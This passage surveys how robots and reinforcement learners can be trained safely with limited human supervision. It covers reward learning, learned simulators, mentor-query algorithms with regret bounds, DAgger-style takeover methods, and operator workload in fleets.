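*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) learns a reward function without any recordings. A language model first lists measurable features of the task. For pandemic rules, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The algorithm then makes up pairs of outcomes and learns from judgements of which is better. Only the reward function can be learned without recordings, so a robot would still need somewhere safe to practise. In the experiments, a program or a language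 model made the judgements, so the results do not show how much time people would need.

### Whether safe recordings can teach a model about danger

Rahtz and colleagues tested whether ReQueST needs recorded accidents, since a dynamics model that has never seen a fall has no example of one to copy. They deleted every recording that contained a fall or contact with a block, trained new dynamics models on the rest, had contractors rate new clips and trained new reward models on those ratings. The resulting agents were about as safe as before.

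The agents did not need recorded falls because the contractors gave the lowest rating to any position too close to the edge. The dynamics model had to show only the approach to the edge, which the safe recordings contained. This works when a visible warning comes before the harm. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this case with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups instead, hoping that the model will generalise.

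The recordings must also include situations close enough to the danger. If every operator stops the delivery robot a metre from the kerb, the dynamics model has no data about the last metre. Operators may therefore have to drive nearer to traffic than they would on a normal delivery, which makes recording riskier. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle that stops gently against foam barriers.

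Some uses of a learned simulator require it to show the accident itself. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches a video model for plausible bad outcomes. Such models turn random noise into a video, and the same action can have different results depending on the noise. The algorithm adjusts the noise until a second model, which can interpret video, detects a described event, such as a collision. A further term in the objective keeps the noise statistically ordinary, because unusual noise produces impossible videos.

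When Seo and colleagues applied the search to a driving model that had not been trained on collisions, the model could not produce any. Random videos from a version trained on collisions matched the descriptions better than the search results did. A driving model trained on safe recordings may therefore be good enough for teaching a robot to keep its distance, but it cannot be relied on to predict which plans end in a crash.

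### Rating real behaviour afterwards

People can also rate recordings of the learner's own behaviour. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a method that alternates between letting the agent act and having an evaluator review what it did. The evaluator can label a whole trajectory, marking it as unsafe if anything unsafe happened. This takes far fewer labels than judging every moment, and no one has to build a dynamics model.

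The algorithm must then work out which moments were dangerous. It gives every moment the label of its trajectory and estimates the probability that a situation s is safe as

p(s) = d_safe(s) / (d_safe(s) + d_unsafe(s)),

where d_safe and d_unsafe measure how often s occurs in trajectories with each label. If p(s) is below one half, the algorithm treats s as unsafe. Suppose the delivery robot waits at the kerb at the start of every crossing and makes a dangerous move in 60 of its first 100. Waiting then appears in 40 safe crossings and 60 unsafe ones, so its estimated probability is 0.4, and the robot learns to avoid waiting.

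This error makes the agent too cautious. With enough feedback, the learned cost never understates the danger. Shorter segments reduce the error but require more labels. Splitting a 30-second crossing into five-second segments takes six labels instead of one. In the driving tests, Chirra and colleagues had to label single moments, because an untrained car behaved so dangerously that every longer segment would have been unsafe.

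They also reduced the number of reviews by showing the evaluator only trajectories with enough unfamiliar situations. In a comparison, this method gave better results with about 1,950 queries than other selection methods did with 2,000. Queries became rarer as the agent ran out of new situations. A program supplied all the labels, so the experiments did not measure the effect of human mistakes.

These labels are given to real behaviour, so they come too late to prevent the first accident. On a street, the method would still need a supervisor who can intervene, whereas ReQueST collects its first ratings before the robot acts.

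### Large video models

Since 2025, researchers have built learned simulators from much larger video models, which can show a wide range of objects and places. These simulators can reduce the time people spend arranging dangerous tests. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Google DeepMind video model on robot data. They used an image editor to add hazards to photographs of a robot's workspace, and the video model predicted what the robot's policy would do there.

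In one video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This confirms that some of the predicted dangers were real, but it does not show how many others the videos missed.

People still had to judge whether the robot had succeeded in each eight-second video, and the team ran more than 1,600 real trials to check the predictions. The model ranked different policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos. Running these trials is worthwhile if the simulator is then used for many later policies, but each new kind of task may need its own trials.

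*StressDream* reduces the effort of finding rare failures. In tests of a robot arm, its search raised the share of known failures revealed in the videos from 54% to 94%. Seo and colleagues then gave less weight to demonstrations that could plausibly have failed, and the robot's success rate rose from 39% to 71%. To prepare the video model, however, people recorded about 150 remote-controlled attempts, including failures, for each of six tasks, or around 900 in total. People also judged the resulting videos.

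Automatic judges could take over some of this work. *WorldGym* (2025) uses a model that interprets images and text to decide whether a robot in a generated video has completed its task. But such a judge may need human labels of its own. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes World-Env, which trains robot policies inside a video model from five demonstrations per task. Using an existing model to judge success helped little and could make learning worse on harder tasks. The feedback became useful only after the judge had trained on labelled examples.

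Training a policy in a video model is also harder than testing one. *Dream to Remember* (2026) does not train a reward model inside one large simulator, because the simulator was not accurate enough for improving a policy. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that the policy reaches only after it has changed. The system World-VLA-Loop therefore keeps updating its simulator with data from the latest policy. If a real robot has to collect those data, someone must supervise it each time.

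## Mathematical guarantees for learners that ask for help

A learner can also start in the real environment and ask a person what to do when it is unsure. Because the answer arrives before the learner acts, it can prevent even the first accident. Several researchers have tried to prove how many questions such a learner needs and how safe it will be. Their theorems show which assumptions make safe learning possible, and their formulas indicate how quickly the number of questions grows as the task becomes more complicated.

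### Why a learner needs outside information

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the learner has to choose between two untried actions. One leads permanently to a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads permanently to a reward of 0. Suppose the learner picks action A with probability 0.7. On average, it loses 30% of the available reward if A is the good action and 70% if A is the bad one. Picking each action with probability 0.5 minimizes the worst-case expected loss, at 50%, so over a million steps no learner can guarantee an expected loss much below 500,000.

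*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a similar trap for a learner that is already in a good state. One action keeps it there, and the other moves it permanently to a bad state. The learner must take one of the two at every step, so it cannot stay safe by doing nothing.

Some theories obscure this problem by comparing the learner only with what it could still achieve from its present situation. By that measure, a delivery robot at the bottom of a canal performs perfectly, because nothing it does there could improve the outcome. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to learn in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a related result about agents whose performance approaches the best possible in every environment they might face. Such an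 agent has to keep trying everything, so every conceivable event, including its own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about.

### Regret and sublinear queries

Plaut and colleagues give the learner a mentor, a person who shows, when asked, which action they would take. They measure success by regret, the difference between the total reward the mentor would expect to collect and the total the learner expects to collect. Both start in the same state and then go their own ways for T steps:

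Regret = E[Σ r(mentor's state and action at step t)] − E[Σ r(learner's state and action at step t)].

If the mentor would have reached Heaven but the learner goes to Hell, the regret grows by 1 at every step there, whatever the learner does.

Plaut and colleagues require both regret and the number of queries to be sublinear in T, the number of steps, which means that their average per step goes to zero as T grows. They require both because a learner could eliminate regret by always asking, or eliminate queries by never asking. A learner that asks √T questions asks 100 in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, so the share of steps with a question falls from 1% to 0.1%. A learner that asks at every tenth step doesn't meet the requirement, because its share stays at 10%.

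### How the learner decides when to ask

Their algorithm combines a default learner, which tries to predict the mentor's action, with a memory of earlier questions. At each step it does the following:

1. The default learner proposes an action. It keeps a list of candidate policies with weights and chooses between actions at random, in proportion to the weight behind each.
2. The algorithm looks up the most similar remembered situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
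3. If the distance to this situation is above a threshold ε, the learner asks, takes the action the mentor shows, and stores the situation and the answer.
4. Otherwise the learner takes the proposed action.
5. At random steps, the learner also asks in order to test its candidate policies. Those that would have answered differently lose about two-thirds of their weight relative to the others.

Suppose the delivery robot is at the kerb, a van is 30 metres away, and the default learner proposes to advance. The memory contains a case with a van at 29 metres, but the mentor waited, so that case does not count. The nearest case in which the mentor advanced had the van at 60 metres. That differs from the current distance by 30 metres, so if the threshold is 5 metres, the robot asks for help.

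The learner never has to observe a reward or recognise a danger. Everything it knows about safety comes from the mentor's answers.

### What the guarantee assumes

The central assumption, local generalization, is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe when taking action a in situation s, and let π(s) be the mentor's choice there. For any two situations s and s′,

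|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′),

where the constant L limits how fast the danger can change. If L is 0.0001 per metre and the threshold is 5 metres, reusing a remembered answer adds at most 0.05% to the risk at that step.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the learner describes situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps for any spot larger than 3 millimetres, a description based only on size would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres close together, while a better description would place them far apart. The learner does not need to be given this better description or the value of L, but it needs a perfectly reliable way to measure how far its current situation is from its nearest relevant memory.

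The mentor must also follow a fixed policy and answer before the learner acts, and the learner must be able to observe everything relevant about its situation. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues showed in an earlier paper what goes wrong without this last condition. They divide a range of possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous, but the learner has to choose repeatedly.

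For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action in this construction causes a catastrophe with an average probability of one in 40,000. A learner with 1,000 questions can find the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times. The mentor would certainly avoid a catastrophe, but the learner's chance of avoiding one is roughly 1 in 77,000.

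A simple policy class prevents this, because the learner can infer some of the mentor's decisions from others. Suppose the mentor advances whenever the gap in traffic is longer than some fixed number of seconds. Once the mentor has advanced into a gap of 4 seconds, the learner knows that the mentor would advance into any longer gap. The usual measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations where every combination of decisions matches some policy in the class. The class of gap rules has VC dimension 1, since no such rule advances at 4 seconds and waits at 6.

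For classes with a finite VC dimension, the theorem also assumes that the environment does not concentrate on a few borderline situations. The theorem holds without this assumption if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement. Even some simple classes fail to meet it, including the gap rule when gaps can have any length.

### How the proof works

Plaut and colleagues start with an easy problem and apply three reductions, steps that each turn a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

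In the easy problem, the learner predicts the mentor's action at every step and then sees the correct action, and mistakes do no lasting harm. If the policy class has VC dimension d, known algorithms make at most about d log T mistakes in T steps. In the first reduction, the learner sees the correct action at only about k randomly chosen steps, which multiplies this bound by about T/k.

In the second reduction, mistakes become dangerous and the learner gains the memory with its threshold, ε. The learner can now make a mistake only when it is within ε of a situation in which the mentor took the same action. Each mistake therefore adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. A smaller threshold makes each mistake safer but requires more questions, because the remembered situations must cover the space more densely. The number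 of questions needed grows as 1/εⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions (the measurements that describe a situation).

The third reduction extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, without changing the algorithm. It splits the regret into two parts. The first comes from the learner reaching worse situations than the mentor would have, and the second from it acting worse than the mentor would in the situations it reaches. If the algorithm keeps its total added risk in the second problem below R in every environment that meets the assumptions, the first part is at most T × R and the second at most R. The regret is then sublinear if R shrinks to zero as T grows.

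Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Apart from constants and a logarithm, both the regret and the number of queries then grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

They believe this is the first result of its kind for environments with irreversible errors and infinitely many states.

### What the query bound means for a supervision budget

The exponent is always below 1, so the share of steps on which the learner asks a question goes to zero. But the number of questions in a million steps is still large. The figures in the table omit constants and are based on five seconds of the mentor's time per answer.

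| Dimensions (n) | Queries in 1,000,000 steps | Share of steps | Mentor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 44 hours |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 139 hours |
| 4 | 250,000 | 25% | 349 hours |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 741 hours |

The delivery robot makes five decisions a second, or a million in about 56 hours. One vehicle's distance and speed are two dimensions. Including the robot's own position and speed makes four, and adding a second vehicle makes six. With four dimensions, the mentor would spend more than six times as long answering as the robot spends driving.

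Waiting for questions to become rare does not help much. By the same formula, the share of steps with a question falls to 1% after 100^(2n+2) steps. In one dimension that is 100 million steps, or about 231 days of continuous driving. In two dimensions it is a trillion steps, which would take more than 6,000 years, and in ten it would take far longer than the age of the universe. The total number of questions also keeps rising as the share falls. By the time the share reached 1% in one dimension, the learner would have asked a million questions, which would take almost 1,400 hours to answer.

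In low dimensions, most of these questions are random tests of the candidate policies. With two dimensions and a million steps, the formula allows 100,000 random questions but only about 10,000 questions about unfamiliar situations. Better detection of unfamiliar situations would therefore barely reduce this bound.

The safety guarantee weakens in the same way. The limit on the total added risk of catastrophe includes the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is 0.1 for two dimensions and a million steps. This factor is multiplied by L and by a term that includes d log T, where log T alone is about 14. Unless L is small, the limit exceeds 1 and therefore doesn't constrain a probability.

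These are worst-case bounds, and a real learner could do better. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as only barely sublinear when n is large and do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. The list of candidate policies is another obstacle. It could contain up to 41 million policies for a million steps, according to a formula in their earlier paper, even with a VC dimension of 1. They suggest giving the learner recorded data at the start so that it would not need to ask questions across the whole space.

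Engineers can also have the robot ask about larger decisions. If it asks at most once per crossing, a million steps become about 6,700 decisions. With four dimensions, the formula then gives about 2,800 questions, which take less than four hours to answer. However, each answer commits the robot for 30 seconds, during which a small difference in traffic can matter a lot, so L would be larger. The robot would also have to handle any surprise in the middle of the road without help.

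### Learners that reason about possible worlds

Kosoy's learner decides when to ask for help without measuring similarity. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser. It draws one at random, weighted by current probability, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it lets the adviser choose. It removes hypotheses from the list when they become too improbable.

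This works if the adviser never destroys long-term value and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The learner can then approach the best possible performance even if the adviser is otherwise mediocre. By contrast, the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor.

Kosoy's bound on the number of requests also looks much lower if we consider only the planning horizon, because it grows as the horizon's fourth root. A discount factor of 0.999999 corresponds to a horizon of about a million steps, which gives about 32 requests. But the bound also grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so 100 hypotheses raise it to about 32,000, and 100 hypotheses are very few for a street. The proof also requires a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues object that a learner could then eventually ask about every state, whereas in the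 real world the exact same state never occurs twice.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows far more complicated environments, in which the future may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent assigns a probability to each model in a possibly infinite set of world models. It keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, then chooses the policy whose worst result across these models is best.

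To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs. It calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It lets the mentor act if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking goes to zero.

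Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be any such event, for instance a robot breaking through the railing of a bridge. The agent also considers an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until E happens, after which every reward is zero. As long as E has not happened, no observation can count against the imaginary world without counting equally against the real one. If β is high enough, the imaginary world therefore stays among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. With probability at least

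1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the agent's initial belief in the imaginary world, the agent never causes E for the first time on its own. Nobody has to describe E in advance. If w is one in a million, however, β must be at least 0.99999999 to bring the risk below 1%. A long period in which only the mentor acts can help by giving the agent a higher belief to start from.

The theorem also covers events that are new but harmless, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot would probably let the mentor be the first to cross a newly built footbridge. The agent does more than copy the mentor, however. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, and the agent learns to prefer the one that earns twice as much.

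Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is impractical to compute except with very simple models. Their results on performance and on how often the agent asks for help hold only in the limit, so a planner cannot use them to budget for the number of questions in the first million steps.

### Learners that must never answer wrongly

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know". A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The learner sees the right answer whenever it says "I don't know". The number of times it does so must be bounded, ideally by a number that grows slowly with the size of the problem.

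One example is a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain troublemaker is present without a certain peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two people are. With 20 customers there are about a million possible groups, so an owner who memorised the result for each group might have to say "I don't know" a million times. But there are only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The owner can keep a list of them, make a prediction when all the remaining pairs give the same one, and otherwise say "I don't know". Each time the owner says this, the outcome eliminates at least one pair, so it happens fewer than 380 times.

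Random outcomes slow learning. By their formula, the learner needs about 740 observations to estimate the probability of a single event to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to estimate it to within 1 point.

A ban on all errors can also require a very large number of questions. Suppose a crossing is safe when every condition on an unknown list holds, and the list is drawn from 40 possible conditions. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can learn the list with at most 41 of them, while one that isn't might have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times. The first learner answers "unsafe" whenever it is uncertain, so its only mistakes are waiting when it could have gone. Those mistakes are harmless for the delivery robot, so a designer could avoid most of the questions by forbidding the robot only from crossing when it is unsafe. Someone would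 still have to tell the robot when it had waited unnecessarily.

Li and colleagues assume that the right rule is among those the learner considers. If it is not, the limit on how often the learner admits ignorance should still hold, but its answers may be wrong. Their framework also covers only the accuracy of predictions. The R-max method, which treats untried actions as excellent, uses knowledge of what it has not learned to seek out the unknown. To use this knowledge for safety, designers must have the learner ask a person instead of trying the unknown action.

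### Paying to see the reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the learner chooses an action and can then ask how good the result was, with a fixed penalty for each question. It aims to maximise the total reward minus the total penalty, so its objective directly accounts for the human's time.

In the simplest version, the learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with fixed average rewards and incurs a penalty each time it asks to see a reward. The best strategy is to ask at every step for some time and then never again. A learner that doesn't ask at a given step learns nothing and has less time left to use later information, so if asking was not worthwhile before, it is not worthwhile now. In the worst case, regret over n steps grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when asking carries no penalty. For a million steps, n^(2/3) is 10,000 and n^(1/2)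 is 1,000.

The hard part is deciding when to stop asking for observations. One more observation usually doesn't change which option looks best, so a learner that considers only the next one stops too early. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many observations it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. The learner keeps asking while the cost of those observations is below an adjustable multiple of the expected loss from committing now. The rule never quite beat the best alternative in their tests, but it was more reliable across different observation costs.

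Some questions about rewards are pointless however little the learner knows. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position cannot improve any decision. A delivery robot should not ask about the reward for reaching the depot door if every route passes through it.

This approach addresses the cost of supervision but does not prevent catastrophes, because the learner finds out that an action is bad only after taking it. The algorithms are also heuristics that work in tests but have not been proved optimal. Krueger and colleagues point out that a fixed price per question leaves out the cost of keeping a person on call. Schulze and Evans (2018) continued this work in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, and also treated the human labour of constructing rewards as a cost to reduce.

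### When the learner misjudges what is familiar

The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues depends on the learner recognising unfamiliar situations, and experiments show that this recognition can fail badly. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used the video game CoinRun, in which a character has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the tests it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and keep running to the right. A second agent, trained with coins in varying places, served as the mentor.

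Trinh and colleagues first let the agent ask for help whenever it was uncertain which action to take. This got better results than never asking, but the agent mostly asked after reaching the wall at the far right and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level, where help would have mattered. They then added a detector for unusual observations, which worked better. However, asking at random moments clearly beat the rules based on uncertainty and did about as well as the detector.

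To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules for asking for help directly on the test levels. One used the screen image, and it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other used only the agent's internal description of the screen. It asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), and it had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. They conclude that the agent's description probably did not include the coin. During training, the agent could succeed by running right, without tracking the coin's position.

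Such an agent violates local generalization. Its internal representations of two screens can be almost identical even though only one screen requires a jump, and no threshold can separate them. A delivery robot trained only on streets without trams might ignore the rails and treat a tram stop as an ordinary kerb. Giving the detector the raw image does not necessarily solve the problem. In CoinRun, this barely improved on the uncertainty-based rules, possibly because the coin takes up very few pixels.

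### When the mentor is wrong or unavailable

Because regret compares the learner with its mentor, the guarantee allows the learner to be as dangerous as the mentor. If the mentor would have a collision in one crossing out of 10,000, it would have a 49% chance of at least one collision in a million steps, which contain about 6,700 crossings. A learner with the same chance would have no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid those uses if there is no such mentor.

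The proof also assumes that the mentor always follows the same policy, so occasional slips are a problem. If a tired mentor advances by mistake even once, the algorithm stores that answer permanently. When the default learner later proposes to advance in a similar situation, the robot does not ask for help because the situation looks familiar. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes a learner that can correct an expert's answers instead of just following them. Its bound includes the losses from choosing the wrong questions and from predicting badly while the learner is still working out the corrections. It assumes that a fixed formula for each expert gives the best corrections, which suits an expert who is consistently too cautious better than one whose attention occasionally lapses.

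Liaw and Plaut (2025) argue in *Learning When Not to Learn* that providing a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical. They replace the mentor with an option to abstain, which always earns zero, while acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that always acts at the first step can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret, because it cannot safely find out where acting is better than abstaining. Their algorithm acts only within a limited distance of what is familiar, and only where the evidence so far does not show that acting is harmful.

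This removes the cost of supervision, but only if doing nothing is safe. The delivery robot can safely abstain at the kerb, but stopping in the middle of the road may be its most dangerous option.

### When the harm began before the question

A supervisor who watches for danger may notice too late that a delivery robot left the depot with a weak battery and will stop on a railway crossing. A mentor who shows the robot what to do can prevent this more easily. If the robot asks for help at the depot, the mentor charges the battery, perhaps out of habit, and the robot learns to do the same. Cohen and Hutter similarly argue that a person may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

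The robot asks for help at the depot only if its description of the situation includes the battery level. Otherwise, it can't distinguish leaving with a weak battery from leaving with a full one, so it drives off without asking. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the learner can observe everything that matters. It also compares the learner and mentor from the same starting state. If a run begins with the robot already stuck on the tracks, the mentor could not have saved it either, so the regret is zero even though a train destroys the robot.

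The guarantees also assume that no time passes while the mentor answers. A person may need five seconds to take in the scene, and a robot travelling at 2 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time. To ask while it could still stop safely, the robot would have to predict several seconds ahead that it was about to enter an unfamiliar situation. None of the bounds accounts for errors in such predictions.

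## Supervising robots while they learn

A real robot keeps moving while it waits for an answer, so its designers have to choose whether the person or the robot decides when the person takes control. A person who makes that decision has to watch the whole time. If the robot decides, the person can do other work in between, but may not be watching when the robot fails to ask for help.

### When the person decides

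The simplest way to teach a robot from a person is behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded actions. It works poorly once small errors carry the robot into situations that the person never recorded. An algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) therefore lets the partly trained policy control the robot some of the time and collects the person's actions in the situations the robot reaches. At each step, a weighted random choice determines whether the robot obeys the person or the policy.

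Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people steer badly under this arrangement. A driver who turns the wheel and sees the car respond only some of the time perceives a delay and may overcorrect. In their human-gated version, the policy drives until the person sees it heading into danger. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and hands control back. The algorithm adds only the person's actions during these recoveries to the training data.

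The test road had two lanes and a stationary car about every 30 metres. Each policy started from 10,000 recorded actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the last round, the human-gated policy got into danger so rarely that the driver recorded fewer than 2,000. On a real car with simulated obstacles, this policy had no collisions and never left the road. Over about a kilometre each, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. If the human-gated policy drove about as far, having no collisions rules out only rates above roughly three per kilometre.

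The test on the real car needed two people, a driver who could see the simulated obstacles and a safety driver who monitored the vehicle. Human gating does not reduce the time a person spends watching. Kelly and colleagues warn that it doesn't suit tasks in which a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

The takeovers do show when the robot needs help. The policy consists of several neural networks, and its "doubt" is high when they disagree about what to do. Kelly and colleagues logged the doubt at every takeover and set a threshold by averaging the values from the last quarter of the log, when the policy was closest to its final form. In simulation, the finished policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in situations with doubt below the threshold, and 7.5 when it started in situations above it. They used the threshold only to evaluate the policy, but a robot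 could also use a similar one to decide when to call for help.

### When the robot decides

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot call a person for either of two reasons. One is novelty, which they measure by disagreement between networks, much like doubt. The other is risk, because a familiar situation can still be difficult. For a state s and an action a,

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

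where Q estimates the probability that the robot will complete its task, with later success counting for less.

The planner chooses the share α of time steps at which the robot may call, and the algorithm sets each threshold at the level that a share α of past states exceeded. Suppose the delivery robot has recorded 1,000 decisions and α is 1%. The algorithm sorts the risk estimates from lowest to highest and takes the 990th, which might be 0.60. The robot then calls whenever its estimated risk of not completing the crossing is above 0.60. The algorithm sets the novelty threshold the same way.

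The conditions for handing control back to the robot are stricter. The estimated risk must be below the median of past estimates, which might be 0.10, and the robot's proposed action must be close to what the person is doing. The gap between this threshold and the 0.60 threshold for giving the person control keeps control from flipping back and forth.

The novelty and risk tests each have their own allowance of α, so the total can reach twice α. With α at 1%, Hoque and colleagues measured novelty calls at 1.15% of steps and risk calls at 0.79%, or 1.94% together. At that rate, a delivery robot that makes 18,000 decisions an hour would make about 350 calls an hour. To get six calls an hour, a planner would have to set α to one in 6,000. Estimating the threshold for so small an α takes a lot of data, because only about 17 of every 100,000 recorded decisions would be above it.

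This method controls the number of calls but does not guarantee safety. If 2% of states are dangerous and the robot may call for help in only 1%, half of the dangerous states get no help, even if the robot ranks states perfectly by danger. If engineers recalculate the thresholds after the robot moves to a busier district, the thresholds rise and the number of calls stays the same. By contrast, the learners with proven guarantees ask for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar enough, however many questions that takes.

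Another problem is that risk is defined as the chance of not finishing the task. Driving between two vans would count as low risk if the robot got through 999 times in 1,000, even if the one failure ended in a collision. For use on a street, engineers would need to estimate the chance of a collision separately.

*ASkDAgger* (2025) instead adjusts the threshold to track a chosen performance measure, such as sensitivity, which is how often the learner asks for help when it needs it. The learner also shows the teacher its planned action, so the teacher can approve a good plan without having to demonstrate it. Sensitivity is a better target for safety than a number of calls, but estimating it requires knowing how often the learner went wrong without asking.

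### The cost of each handover

Hoque and colleagues express the burden on the supervisor as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of handovers per attempt, L is the time lost in each handover and I is the number of actions the person takes before handing back. They compared four methods on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and put it over a peg. SafeDAgger calls a person when it predicts that its action will differ from theirs, and LazyDAgger changes the rule for handing back so that each takeover lasts longer. The human effort in the table is the average for successful attempts during training.

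| Method | Who decides | Takeovers per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Successes without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, but it took more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger. By the formula, its burden is 0.88L + 43.6 and HG-DAgger's is 1.49L + 20.3, where L is the number of steps each handover adds. ThriftyDAgger is therefore less of a burden only if a handover adds more than about 38 steps.

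However, the formula leaves out the time a person spends watching. With HG-DAgger, the person also had to watch the 97 steps per attempt that the robot controlled, which brings the total to about 117 steps. Someone who is already watching loses little time in taking over. When watching time is included, ThriftyDAgger takes less of the person's time as long as each handover takes up less than about 84 steps. A planner therefore has to know what the supervisor would otherwise be doing. If the supervisor has to stay beside the robot anyway, having the robot call for help saves very little time.

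Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With methods that let the robot decide when to call for help, the participants played a card-matching game between calls. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots called about 8 times and completed 9.2 tasks on average, while the participants found 33 pairs of cards. With SafeDAgger, the robots called 22 times and completed 3.0 tasks, and the participants found only 18 pairs. With HG-DAgger, the participants had to watch all three robots, which left no time for the game, yet the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. Because the robots were simulated, a missed call could not cause any physical damage.

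In a physical test, a surgical robot had to lay a cable around four pegs. Without help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, too small a difference to show that either is better. Both succeeded every time when they could get help.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants controlled the robots for 179 of the 350 steps in each session, or about 60 steps per robot. At that rate, one person could have supervised at most five robots, and only if no two ever needed help at the same time.

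Overlapping calls lower the limit further. Suppose each delivery robot calls six times an hour and each call takes one minute, so a robot needs help 10% of the time. If one person looks after five robots, the chance that at least one of the other four needs help when a robot calls is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

A robot in the middle of the road may not be able to wait for help. Sharing operators makes waiting less likely, even with the same number of robots per person. If two people look after ten robots together, a robot that needs help has to wait only when at least two of the other nine already need it, which has a probability of about 23%.

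The calculation assumes that robots need help independently of one another, but robots with the same software often fail together, as Waymo's cars did at closed lanes. A delivery fleet that meets a new kind of roadworks could make many calls at once. If a company staffs for the average number of calls, waits will be longest when many robots need help at the same time. The ratio of robots to operators is therefore little use for judging safety unless the company also publishes how often its robots call, how long they wait and what they do in the meantime.

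### Dividing people among a fleet

In a fleet, someone also has to decide which robot gets help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this problem for N robots and a smaller number M of people. All the robots run the same policy, so a correction to one of them improves the others too. They measure success by the return on human effort:

ROHE = E[ (M/N) × total reward of all robots / (1 + total human time) ].

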